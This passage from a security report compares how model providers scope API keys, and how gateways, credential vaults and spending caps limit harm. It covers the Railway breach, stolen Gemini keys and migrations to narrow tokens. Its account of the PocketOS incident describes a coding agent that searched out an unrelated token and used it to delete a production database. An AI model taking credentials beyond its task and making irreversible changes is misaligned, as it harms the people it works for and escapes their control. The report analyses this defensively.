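Mistral, a smaller French provider, uses a separate type of key for account management. According to its *Admin API overview* in November 2026, a standard key never gives administrative access. Admin keys are available only to customers on Enterprise plans, on request. Everyone else manages the account by hand, so an agent on a cheaper plan can't be given an administrative key by mistake. Standard keys are guaranteed to be "inference-only" only in the loose sense, since they may also give access to stored resources.

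DigitalOcean, a cloud company that runs open models and resells commercial ones, offers keys specifically for inference. As of November 2026, a customer can limit each key to chosen models and to requests from one private network, according to DigitalOcean's *How to Create and Manage Model Access Keys*. A key for all models can also run batch jobs, but only if the customer ticks a box. Nobody can change a key's models or network after it is created, so an intruder in the customer's account couldn't expand an existing key's access.

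A customer can also set a monthly dollar budget for each key. By default, DigitalOcean only sends an email when spending reaches the budget, but the customer can choose to have the key paused. DigitalOcean checks billing periodically, so a runaway agent can exceed the budget before its key is paused.

DigitalOcean's design is weak for AI agents, the programs that most need narrow keys, because a person has to create each model access key in the web console. For automation that can't use the console, DigitalOcean suggests a personal access token, and it gives an AI agent as an example. That token works across the company's whole API and isn't subject to the budget on any model access key. A person can still create a narrow key for an agent, but a company that sets up hundreds of agents automatically would find this tedious and might well use the tokens instead.

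Modular, which also hosts models, comes closest to offering a simple switch for inference-only access. In August 2026, customers creating a Modular key could select "Model access", which lets the key run any model available to the organisation, "Developer access", which lets it manage deployments and other resources, or both. Modular recommends organisation keys, which belong to a service account, for automated programs. The service account always has the Developer role, but a key's scope also limits what the key can do, so one with only "Model access" should still be inference-only. However, anyone in the organisation can view and copy an organisation key at any time.

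The table compares these credentials, leaving out Claude Platform on AWS.

| Credential | What it allows besides running a model | Closest definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock long-term key with the policy in AWS's instructions | Reading stored resources, changing guardrails, training and deleting custom models, buying capacity | Loose | AWS, April 2026 |
| Bedrock short-term key | Whatever its creator may do | Depends on the creator | AWS, July 2026 |
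| Bedrock Mantle inference policy | Reading everything in the customer's projects | Nominal | AWS, April 2026 |
| Azure API key | Fine-tuning, batches, assistants | Loose | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Azure role: Cognitive Services OpenAI User | Reading files, managing assistants and responses | Between strict and loose | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| Gemini API key | Other operations in the Gemini API | Loose | Google, September 2026 |
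| Vertex AI custom role with one permission | Nothing | Strict | Google Cloud, March 2026 |
| Mistral standard key | No account management | At least loose | Mistral, November 2026 |
| DigitalOcean model access key | Batches, if the customer allows them | Strict | DigitalOcean, November 2026 |
| Modular key with "Model access" only | Nothing | Strict | Modular, August 2026 |

The two strict static keys in the table come from hosts much smaller than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They are evidence that a provider can offer the choice as a checkbox, without making customers learn a permission language or run an identity provider. This may be easier for smaller hosts because they have fewer operations to sort into groups and fewer existing customers whose programs might break.

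### Gateways

A gateway is a server that sits between a company's agents and its model providers. It holds the provider's key and gives each agent a different key that works only at the gateway. When an agent sends a request, the gateway checks the agent's key. It can also check whether the agent may use the requested model and has any budget left. If the request passes these checks, the gateway replaces the agent's key with the provider's key and forwards the request.

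The agent never holds a credential that the provider would accept. If the gateway forwards only requests to run a model, the agent's key is inference-only in the strict sense, however broad the provider's key is. An Anthropic customer with no identity provider could get a narrow static key this way.

A gateway can also enforce rules that a key's scope can't. An agent with an inference-only key can still run the most expensive model all night. A gateway can prevent this by tracking and limiting each agent's spending, or by restricting the agent to a list of cheaper models. DigitalOcean's keys can apply both limits to the Anthropic and OpenAI models it resells. A company that uses several providers can set these rules once in the gateway.

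OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to models from many providers, has its own version of workload identity federation, which it offered to Business and Enterprise customers in November 2026. The resulting token lasts at most 15 minutes and has one of two scopes, "inference" or "management". OpenRouter refuses inference tokens on management endpoints and management tokens on inference endpoints, so a developer who gives an agent the wrong kind of token will notice at once, as with OpenAI's Admin keys.

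OpenRouter also guards against a problem that can occur at Anthropic, where a leftover static key silently takes the place of federation. Its plug-in for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files, reports an error if a customer supplies both a stored key and a federation policy, and nothing runs until the customer removes one.

A short-lived token can be awkward to revoke. Deleting a federation policy stops OpenRouter from issuing new tokens, but existing tokens keep working for up to 15 minutes. To cut an agent off immediately, an administrator has to disable the API key that the token stands for, because OpenRouter checks whether that key is enabled on every request.

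### Keeping the key out of the model's reach

A credential broker or vault does the same swap for any service an agent uses, such as GitHub or a company's own database. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such product in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They all work for Corvic AI, which makes the product.

In Corvic's vault, an administrator creates a connector, a record of a service's address and the secret needed to log in. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that address, a trusted component outside the agent's sandbox adds the secret. Because the secret never appears in the model's prompt or sandbox, the model can't leak it, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

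On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox. The first had a connector to FRED, a database of economic statistics, and the second had one to GitHub. Before starting, they wrote down what should happen in each of 16 probes. Their code searched for secrets in the sandbox's environment variables and in 12 places where programs often store credentials. It also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a secret to a request sent to the wrong address.

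All 16 probes went as the researchers expected. The code logged in to GitHub without ever holding the key, and it found no secrets in the sandbox or in the echo services' responses. A request to OpenAI's API failed because it had no credential. The GitHub login matters because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other probes.

One call, to FRED, failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the URL. The researchers scored connectors separately on function and security, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. No secret leaked, but a broker evidently has to know how each service accepts its key.

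The study tested whether the product's basic functions work, but it doesn't show how well the product would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers ran a fixed list of probes and didn't test the vault against a manipulated agent acting freely. They also didn't test redirects, where a legitimate address sends a request on to another one, or a connected service that has been taken over. They list these omissions and recommend independent penetration testing.

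Their estimate of the remaining risk is more useful for deciding whether providers should offer narrow keys. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, with and without the vault, and multiplied the two ratings. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, the smallest proportional drop of the eight. The scores are their judgments of their own product, but their explanation is sound. The vault hides the key from the agent without changing what the key can do, so an agent connected to GitHub with permission to delete repositories can still delete them.

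The same would apply to a model provider's key. Anthropic serves the Messages endpoint and the Admin API from the same host. If a vault checks only the host before adding an administrator's unbound key to a request, an agent can use the connector to remove a colleague from the account without ever seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend that customers check the method and path of each request as well as the host. This in effect rebuilds the provider's authorization check outside the provider.

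### A new holder of the broad key

Every gateway or vault has to store the real credentials somewhere, and it usually stores many together. An attacker who breaks into a gateway might therefore find the keys for every provider the company uses, rather than the one key they might find on a single agent's server. Kenney and colleagues cite a case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted apps. Hugging Face advised those customers to replace their credentials. The customers had to treat all the secrets as exposed, although it isn't known that the intruders used every one.

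A company that adopts a gateway to keep agents away from one administrative key must also keep them away from the gateway's own key. An OpenRouter management key, for example, can create and delete API keys and change guardrails for the whole organisation. The gateway's operator can also read every prompt that passes through it, and if the gateway fails, all the agents behind it stop.

These drawbacks are smaller when the provider offers an inference-only credential, because the gateway can hold that instead of a broad key. An intruder in the gateway could then run up a bill but couldn't read stored files or change who belongs to the account. Without such a credential, the gateway still protects the company from its agents, but they all depend on a gateway that holds a broad key.

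## Which harms a narrow credential prevents, and which it does not

An inference-only credential limits what an agent, or a thief, can do to the customer's account with the model provider. It doesn't stop either of them from running the model, and it doesn't limit what an agent can do with any other credentials it can reach. Several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 were of these two kinds. In one, an agent used a hosting provider's token to delete a company's database. In others, thieves used stolen keys to run models at the owner's expense.

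### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X that weekend, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

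The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. It needed a Railway token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent put the token in the header of a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

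Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the backups disappeared too. The newest one PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The agent's written instructions didn't prevent any of this. When Crane asked it to explain, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a disk through a hosting company's API. Lists of forbidden actions tend to have gaps like this, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to start from a list of permitted ones. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would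 affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits the deletion request, which identified a volume but not an environment.

Published accounts disagree about the date of the incident. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an article republished by the AI Incident Database, gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane wrote that Railway had promoted a new service for agents on 23 April, "the day before our incident", which puts the incident on 24 April. The database's own entry for the incident, under *Railway API*, gives the same date.

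The reports also disagree about the lost data, mostly because the early ones are out of date. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* described PocketOS as running on the three-month-old backup with significant gaps, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". When Crane first posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps a second set of backups off-site for disasters. The remaining harm was therefore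 a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work.

### Would a narrower Railway token have helped?

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could create a token for their whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to one environment. Crane's was an account token, the broadest of these. Railway also had OAuth, which let a user grant detailed permissions to another company's app.

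The two accounts agree on how that happened. Crane got no warning that a token created to manage domains could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

Abdelwahab also makes the doubtful claim that the right scope existed. A project token limits where a program can act, but apparently not what it can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service, so its token would have had to work in the production environment, where the database was. If that token could also delete volumes, the agent could have sent the same request with the same result. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion, but it could not have managed production domains. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Among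 Railway's four options, only OAuth seems to offer anything like that, and Railway designed it for third-party apps, not for a company's own scripts. Anthropic's static keys have the same weakness, since a customer can choose a key's workspace but not the operations it allows.

Cursor's own safeguards also failed. Its documentation says its guardrails can stop commands that could destroy production systems, but the agent used `curl`, an ordinary program for sending web requests, and a filter for dangerous commands may miss one inside a web request. Railway's server was better placed to reject the request because it could identify the requested operation. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* quotes Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, who argued that the agent hadn't gone rogue but had "guessed wrong with root access".

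Railway first made volume deletions through its API reversible. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that API deletions would wait 48 hours too. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. It steers agents towards a server built for them, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools.

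An undo period can reverse some harms that a narrow token can't prevent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway user johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one, although Abdelwahab writes that this agent submits destructive changes for the user's review first. An agent that manages databases may well need permission to delete them, so a scope that fits its job wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake. But a provider can only undo changes to things it still has, so an undo period wouldn't help if a thief had copied a file.

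Crane also wants API providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Anthropic similarly requires a person to create the rule that lets a program get administrative tokens. A confirmation step would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even if the agent had the broadest token. But it would also interrupt scripts that routinely delete volumes, and providers would have to decide which operations are dangerous enough to require it.

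The model credential played no part in the deletion. The agent needed it only to get answers from Claude. With the narrowest key Anthropic could issue, the agent could have received the same answers and sent the same request to Railway. The case is good evidence that companies offering APIs, including model providers, should let customers limit tokens by operation. It also shows that an agent may search for a credential when it gets stuck, and model keys are often stored in the same files as other credentials.

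### Stolen keys and their bills

People who steal model keys usually seem to want to use the model. In February 2026, somebody ran Gemini models for two days on a Google API key stolen from a team of three developers in Mexico, who normally paid about $180 a month. VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* puts the charges for 11 and 12 February at $82,314.44, mostly for the text and image versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the developers tried to negotiate but said Google had not offered to adjust the bill.

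The owner of a prototype app described a smaller but faster theft on Google's developer forum, in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. The app sent its API key to users' browsers in code that anyone could read. The project had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026 it ran up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes, and Google's automated systems suspended it shortly afterwards.

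Thieves can collect many more keys by breaking into a hosting company, because its customers store their keys there as environment variables. In August 2026, intruders broke into Zeabur, a Taiwanese hosting platform, and used its customers' keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) reports that customers lost money and that Zeabur's founder promised compensation.

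Two months later, on 20 and 21 October, an intruder spent about 26 hours in Railway's systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that at most about 100,000 workspaces were affected, or 1.85% of the total. They believe the intruder was looking for AI keys in particular, to sell to middlemen for use in distillation, which means training a model to imitate another using large numbers of its answers. In Railway's first notice, *Security Disclosure* (2026), Cooper described the theft as part of a series of attacks on hosting platforms and told customers that Railway had asked the AI providers to revoke all the keys.

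The unauthorized AI charges totaled about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000...* (2026). Railway promised to cover whatever the providers wouldn't refund, and iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that OpenRouter declined to give refunds.

Inference-only keys would have prevented little or none of this spending, because the thieves ran models, which such keys allow. Someone who plans to resell access to Claude or Gemini doesn't need to open the victim's files or change its member list.

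Other restrictions would have limited the harm more. A buyer elsewhere could do little with a key that works only from the customer's own network addresses, and nothing with an expired one. Anthropic offers both restrictions on static keys. If the hosting company could issue identity tokens to its customers' programs, the customer could have used workload identity federation and kept no long-lived model key in the environment variables.

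The key's scope may have mattered in the February theft. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* mentions Reddit users who blamed Google for changing its rules on whether API keys had to be secret. VPNCentral cites a report by Truffle Security, which searches for leaked credentials, on how many Google keys are exposed on the public internet, and adds that these keys become more dangerous when a project enables Gemini. Suppose a developer had published a key for a harmless service, as Google's rules then allowed, and the key later began to work for Gemini too. The customer would have needed a key that couldn't run models at all, and limiting it to the original service would have prevented the theft.

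### How much a thief can spend

With an inference-only key, the loss has a limit:

loss ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *p* × *t*)

Providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a credential. *C* is the amount left under the customer's spending cap, *r* is the number of tokens the account can process per minute, *p* is the price per token, and *t* is the number of minutes until the key stops working.

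If an account can generate 400,000 tokens of output a minute at $15 per million, a thief who uses all of this capacity spends $6 a minute, or $360 an hour. If the customer revokes the key after 48 hours, the loss is $17,280. If the account had only $2,000 left under its cap, the loss would stop at that amount after about five and a half hours.

The table applies the formula to other credentials on the same account. It assumes that a thief who steals a short-lived token can't get a second one.

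| What the thief steals | Most it can cost |
|---|---|
| Token that expires after ten minutes | $60 |
| Token that expires after an hour | $360 |
| Static key, revoked after 48 hours, with $2,000 left under the cap | $2,000 |
| Static key, revoked after 48 hours, no cap | $17,280 |
| The same uncapped key, if it can also raise the rate limit tenfold | $172,800 |

Real thieves have spent faster than this. The Mexican team's bill averaged about $1,700 an hour, nearly five times the rate in the example. The prototype's bill grew by $9,000 an hour, which would have reached $432,000 over 48 hours. Its owner lost only $6,000 because the spending lasted 40 minutes.

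Customers don't fully control *t*, because they can't react to a theft until they learn of it, and someone else may learn of it first. Railway's engineers received their first alert six and a half hours after the initial break-in, and the company published its notice about 37 hours after the break-in. A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody has noticed the theft. An anonymous Reddit user whose key was exposed at Railway said a $50 cap had contained the damage, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026). This is only one report, but it matches what the formula would predict.

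A prepaid balance can also limit the loss from a stolen key. In Vilius's *What happens when your OpenRouter key gets stolen?*, a developer describes waking up to an OpenRouter balance of zero after someone found the key and used it on a model the developer never uses. OpenRouter sent no alert, but the thief could spend only what was in the account. If an account refills automatically from a credit card, the balance no longer limits the loss.

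A cap must also refuse requests once spending reaches it. Some budgets just send an email, which shortens *t* only if somebody reads it. Even a cap that refuses requests can be exceeded if the provider adds up charges at intervals, as DigitalOcean does. With an hourly check, the thief in the example could overshoot the cap by up to $360. A monthly cap also resets, so a theft that runs from 30 June to 2 July could use up two months' allowance.

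None of this helps if the stolen credential can change the limits. The cap and the rate limit are account settings, so a credential that can manage the account may be able to raise *C* or *r*. If it can also create new credentials, revoking the first one doesn't end the theft. The thief already controls *p* to some extent by choosing the most expensive model available. An inference-only key prevents the thief from raising *C* or *r*, though it doesn't reduce the right-hand side of the formula.

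A thief who stole an administrator's unbound key from Anthropic could very probably use it both to run the model and to raise its rate limit. At OpenAI, the thief would have to steal two keys to do both.

Even without administrative powers, some credentials can spend money on more than running the model. A Bedrock key with the policy in AWS's instructions can buy reserved capacity, so a single request could commit the customer to a large cost regardless of how many tokens they use. An OpenAI key with the default permissions can start fine-tuning jobs. A strict inference-only key prevents both, leaving only the cost of running the model and perhaps some fees for tools that a model request can use, such as web search.

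### Stored data

A thief who wants information may find the account's stored files more valuable than access to the model. Many ordinary keys give the thief access to those files, but a strict inference-only credential generally doesn't.

Victims of the Gemini, Zeabur and Railway thefts mostly reported losses from charges. This is weak evidence that nobody read their files, because an owner notices an $82,000 bill but may not think to look for any trace of a downloaded contract.

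The break-in at Railway shows how a credential meant for one job can give access to a shared store of data. Railway built many customers' software on the same virtual machines, with barriers between the builds. The intruder got partly through one barrier and read files on the machine underneath, including a credential that the build servers used to upload finished builds. Cooper and colleagues write that Railway intended this credential to authorize only the work of completing builds. But the build scheduler treated anyone who held it as a trusted client, and the intruder used it to read records of other builds, some of which contained customers' secrets.

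The same credential could fetch saved copies of code, because the build servers used those copies to work faster. The intruder used it to copy the repository that contained much of Railway's own code, then studied how the company's systems fitted together and quickly found other ways in. According to TechRadar, those routes led to temporary cloud credentials, then to the database of encrypted environment variables and to information on how to decrypt them.

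Railway intended its build credential to be narrow, but it wasn't in practice, because a scope limits a credential only if every system that accepts the credential checks the scope. A model provider that offers an inference-only key faces the same problem and has to refuse that key at every file, session and account endpoint, including any it adds later.

Each build record also contained a better example of a narrow credential, a GitHub token that could download code from only one of the customer's repositories and couldn't change anything in it. A thief could have used the token to copy that code, but not to insert malicious code or open the customer's other repositories. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the intruder downloaded any customer's repository.

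Data stored in a model provider account can be similarly sensitive. A record of an agent's past session may include a password that a user typed or a key that a tool returned. If another agent in the same workspace has a credential that can read such records, an attacker who takes over that agent could find the password and use it elsewhere. An inference-only credential would prevent this, and agents that don't need stored sessions would lose little by using one.

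### Changes to the account

An inference-only credential protects best against changes to the account itself, such as removing members or disabling keys, but these changes are also where there is the least evidence of actual harm. No agent in these incidents used a model provider's key to change its owner's account. The argument for guarding against such changes is based on what the keys allow and on the resemblance to the PocketOS case.

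The lack of a case isn't very reassuring, because the riskiest kind of key is new. Anthropic introduced unbound keys in late August 2026, so agents have had little more than three months to misuse one. Before that, an agent would have needed a separate admin key, as it still would at OpenAI.

The PocketOS incident suggests how such a case might arise. The agent met an obstacle, found a credential that could apparently remove it, and used that credential for something its owner had never intended. An agent that keeps hitting its workspace's rate limit is in a similar position if its own key can raise the limit, except that it wouldn't have to search the disk for a token. With an inference-only key, the attempt would fail with a 403 error, and the agent would have to stop or ask someone.

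The harm would often be easier to repair than a deleted database. An administrator can issue new keys and restore a colleague's role, perhaps within an hour. Until then, every program that used a disabled key would fail. Repair can be harder after a theft, because the thief may already have created new credentials.

Even rare mistakes matter when keys are stolen in bulk. If one in a thousand of the 100,000 workspaces that Railway gave as its upper limit had contained an administrator's unbound key, the intruder would have gained control of up to a hundred accounts with a model provider. That proportion is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real one. A thief can test a large collection of stolen keys automatically and soon find the dangerous ones.

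### What remains under a perfect inference-only credential

Even a perfectly enforced inference-only credential lets its holder spend up to the spending cap. Once spending reaches the cap, the customer's own programs stop working too, so a low cap replaces a large bill with an outage. A company whose product depends on the model may prefer to set a high cap and risk the bill. It can reduce this conflict by giving each agent its own budget, as some gateways do, so that one runaway agent doesn't stop the rest.

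The holder can also call the model for any purpose. An agent could write a script that calls the model directly, bypassing the software that records the agent's work. The provider would still count those calls, but the company's own log would be incomplete. A thief could send requests that break the provider's rules, and the provider would trace them to the customer, who may then lose service. Google suspended the prototype project after the spike in April, and some developers with keys at Railway found that their providers had already revoked them, according to Datta. Both responses limited the damage but also cut off any legitimate program that used the same key.

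If Railway is right about distillation, stolen keys also harm the provider, because a competitor who buys them can collect a model's answers under other people's names. Those answers come from ordinary model requests, so limiting a key to inference does not prevent this.

The largest remaining risk is often the other credentials within the agent's reach. The environment variables at Railway held more than AI keys. Stone (2026), in *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets*, reports that security researcher Taylor Monahan counted about $371,000 taken from more than 200 cryptocurrency addresses and linked the thefts to the breach. Railway had not confirmed the link. If Monahan is right, the thefts came to half as much as the AI charges, and they were harder to contain because a wallet's private key can't be revoked. The owner has to move the money before the thief does. Monahan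 dates the first transfers to at least two hours before Railway publicly disclosed the breach.

Database passwords can be just as powerful. Datta, writing for the database company Prisma, warns that anyone with a Prisma connection string can read and change the whole database, and that customers can't limit a string to certain tables or to reading. Creating a new string doesn't disable the old one, and deleting the old one doesn't end sessions that are already open. An agent with an inference-only model key can still erase its company's entire database if it also holds such a string. Moving the string out of the agent's reach would protect that company far more than narrowing the model key would.

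## How other platforms replaced broad tokens with narrow ones

Other platforms had to deal with broad tokens before model providers did. GitHub, which hosts software code, began letting developers limit a token to chosen repositories and operations in 2022. Hugging Face, Cloudflare and Stripe also added narrow tokens, but all four companies kept issuing broad ones. npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, revoked all of its old tokens in December 2025. Google started replacing its keys in 2026, after a security company showed that keys Google had called harmless also worked for its Gemini models.

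### GitHub

A personal access token lets a program act on GitHub for the user who created it. The older "classic" kind has scopes that limit the types of operation it allows, but according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it covers every repository the user owns and every organisation repository the user can open. A developer who creates one so that an agent can fix a bug in a single repository may also be giving the agent access to the rest of the employer's code.

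GitHub released fine-grained tokens on 18 October 2022. Each token can access the resources of only one user or organisation, and its creator can limit it to particular repositories and set each permission separately. At launch, GitHub (2022) warned that the new tokens couldn't use GraphQL, one of its two main APIs, or reach repositories in more than one organisation. Some other endpoints didn't accept them either.

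GitHub's fine-grained tokens left preview in March 2025. By then, millions of users had made tens of billions of API calls with them, according to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025). GitHub also enabled them for every organisation that hadn't opted out. But users still couldn't use one token across several organisations, nor could they use the tokens to contribute to an open-source project they didn't belong to or to call the APIs for packages and automated checks on code. All of these gaps remained in September 2026, when GitHub was still issuing classic tokens and promising to close the gaps "over time".

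A developer whose program needs just one of the missing operations has to create a classic token, which covers far more than that operation. The developer could give the program two tokens and use the classic one only where necessary, but that takes extra code, and an agent could probably read both tokens anyway.

Fine-grained tokens also involve more waiting, because by default an organisation's owner must approve each one before it can access the organisation's private resources. Classic tokens don't need this approval, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose the broader token. Owners can remove that incentive by blocking classic tokens from the organisation.

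Little seems to have broken at GitHub when it introduced fine-grained tokens, because classic tokens kept working. But other companies' tools were slow to support the new tokens. Sourcegraph's *Batch Changes support for GitHub fine-grained access tokens (experimental)* describes adding that support to a tool that edits code across many repositories, for customers whose rules forbade classic tokens.

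GitHub also sells access to AI models through Copilot, its coding assistant, and one of its fine-grained permissions lets a token make Copilot requests. GitHub publishes a link that opens the token form with only this permission selected. The resulting token can also read public repositories, as every fine-grained token can, but so can anyone on the internet. This makes the token close to a strict inference-only credential. It is also static and needs no identity provider.

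### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's older tokens are either read tokens, which can open every repository their owner can read, including private ones, or write tokens, which can also make changes. Organisations also used to have their own tokens. After the 2024 break-in that exposed customers' stored secrets, Hugging Face removed the organisation tokens within days. In a disclosure quoted by SecurityWeek, it cited better traceability as a benefit, presumably because an action taken with a shared token doesn't identify a person.

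Hugging Face was slower to replace its read and write tokens. In the same disclosure, it promised to withdraw them "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the old ones could. TechTarget quotes Hugging Face calling fine-grained tokens "the new default". Two years later, in August 2026, Hugging Face still offered all three kinds and suggested a read token for "doing inference". A developer who followed this advice would give a program read access to all of the developer's private repositories, even if the program only needed to run models.

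Hugging Face accepts both broad and narrow tokens by default, but administrators at companies on a paid Team or Enterprise plan can change the policy to refuse broad ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face made narrow tokens easier to create. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced five ready-made sets of permissions, including one called "Inference". Each preset has its own web address, so a tutorial can link to a form with the right permissions already selected. These links could matter as much as the form's default, since many developers create their first token while following someone else's instructions.

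Hugging Face had another break-in that month, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) again recommended that users replace their tokens. Replacing one broad token with another would have locked out anyone holding a stolen copy, but theft of the new token could do just as much damage.

### Cloudflare and Stripe

Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their content, gives each user a Global API Key that can do whatever the user can do. In August 2019 it added API tokens, which customers can limit to certain operations on certain websites. Cloudflare recommends the tokens, but in 2025 it still offered the old key. Programs send keys and tokens in different headers, so switching to a token can mean changing a program's code as well as its settings. With no deadline for switching, the owner of a working script has little reason to make that change.

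Stripe, which processes payments, issues secret keys, which can use its whole API, and restricted keys, for which the customer chooses no access, read access or write access to each type of resource. In 2025 Stripe advised developers to give agents restricted keys limited to the functions they need. An agent that answers questions about invoices, for example, could have a key that can't issue refunds. Stripe kept issuing secret keys, so developers could ignore this advice.

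Stripe also marks each key's type with a prefix. Secret keys begin with `sk_` and restricted keys with `rk_`, so a person reviewing an agent's settings can see which kind it has. Keys that are safe to publish in a webpage begin with `pk_`. Google used the same format for keys that were safe to publish and keys that weren't.

### npm

npm's classic tokens had no fine-grained permissions and gave broad access to their owners' accounts. In September 2025, attackers exploited such access with Shai-Hulud, a piece of malware that copied itself from one package to the next. It stole tokens from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. heise online's *After major attack* connects the attack with npm's decision to withdraw its classic tokens.

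GitHub, which owns npm, promised in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) to limit developers to three ways of publishing a package. They could publish from their own computer with two-factor authentication, use a granular token (npm's narrower kind) that lasts seven days, or use trusted publishing, which works like workload identity federation and requires no stored token. GitHub later made seven days the default lifetime for granular tokens and ninety days the maximum.

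npm had offered granular tokens since late 2022, so both kinds coexisted for about three years. The withdrawal itself took ten weeks. On 29 September 2025, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that classic tokens would stop working within five weeks. In early November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) ended the creation of new ones and moved the shutdown to 19 November. The actual date was 9 December, when GitHub permanently revoked every classic token, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

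Some users had less warning. npm (2025) emailed one account holder on 16 October about a first phase of changes that had begun three days earlier. In the email, npm said it would revoke classic tokens in early November, which would have left about three weeks to find and replace them.

Automated builds that still used a classic token failed with a 401 error. In *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry*, CircleCI advised customers to switch to granular tokens or trusted publishing. But npm accepts trusted publishing only from approved build services, and CircleCI was still working toward approval. Its customers therefore had to use granular tokens and replace them at least every ninety days. Anthropic customers without an identity provider have no comparable narrow static key.

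The shutdown also affected developers who only downloaded private packages. ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet* warned them that a login on their computer would now last only two hours, and that a server that installs private packages would need a granular token.

npm's replacement tokens had a serious weakness of their own. An automated build can't answer a 2FA prompt, so in November 2025 GitHub added an option for a token to bypass 2FA. Until the following summer, such a token could also manage the account. A thief could use it to create new tokens or add a maintainer to a package, and so keep access after the owner revoked the first token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on 31 July that these actions, along with changes to organisation membership and to trusted publishing, now require a person to complete a 2FA challenge.

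GitHub made this change on its servers, so owners didn't have to replace their tokens, and builds that never managed an account should have kept working as before. Anthropic could similarly make its Admin API reject unbound keys. The keys could still run models. This would break only the programs that use such a key to administer an account, and those could switch to an Admin API key or federation.

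A stolen bypass token is still dangerous. GitHub's list of blocked actions doesn't include publishing, so a thief can presumably release an infected version of a package. Similarly, a thief with an inference-only key can still run the model.

### Google's keys and Gemini

Every migration so far began with tokens that were too broad from the start. Google's keys became more powerful after it had issued them.

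For years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps and Firebase, its platform for building apps, weren't secret. A Maps key identified the project that Google should bill, and developers had to put it in their webpages for the map to load. Google used the same key format for Gemini. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how an old key could gain access:

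1. A developer creates a key for Maps and pastes it into a public webpage, as Google recommends. The form leaves the key unrestricted by default.
2. Years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try out an idea.
3. The old key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning to the developer who created it.
4. A stranger copies the key from the webpage and uses it to list the project's uploaded files or to run Gemini at the project's expense.

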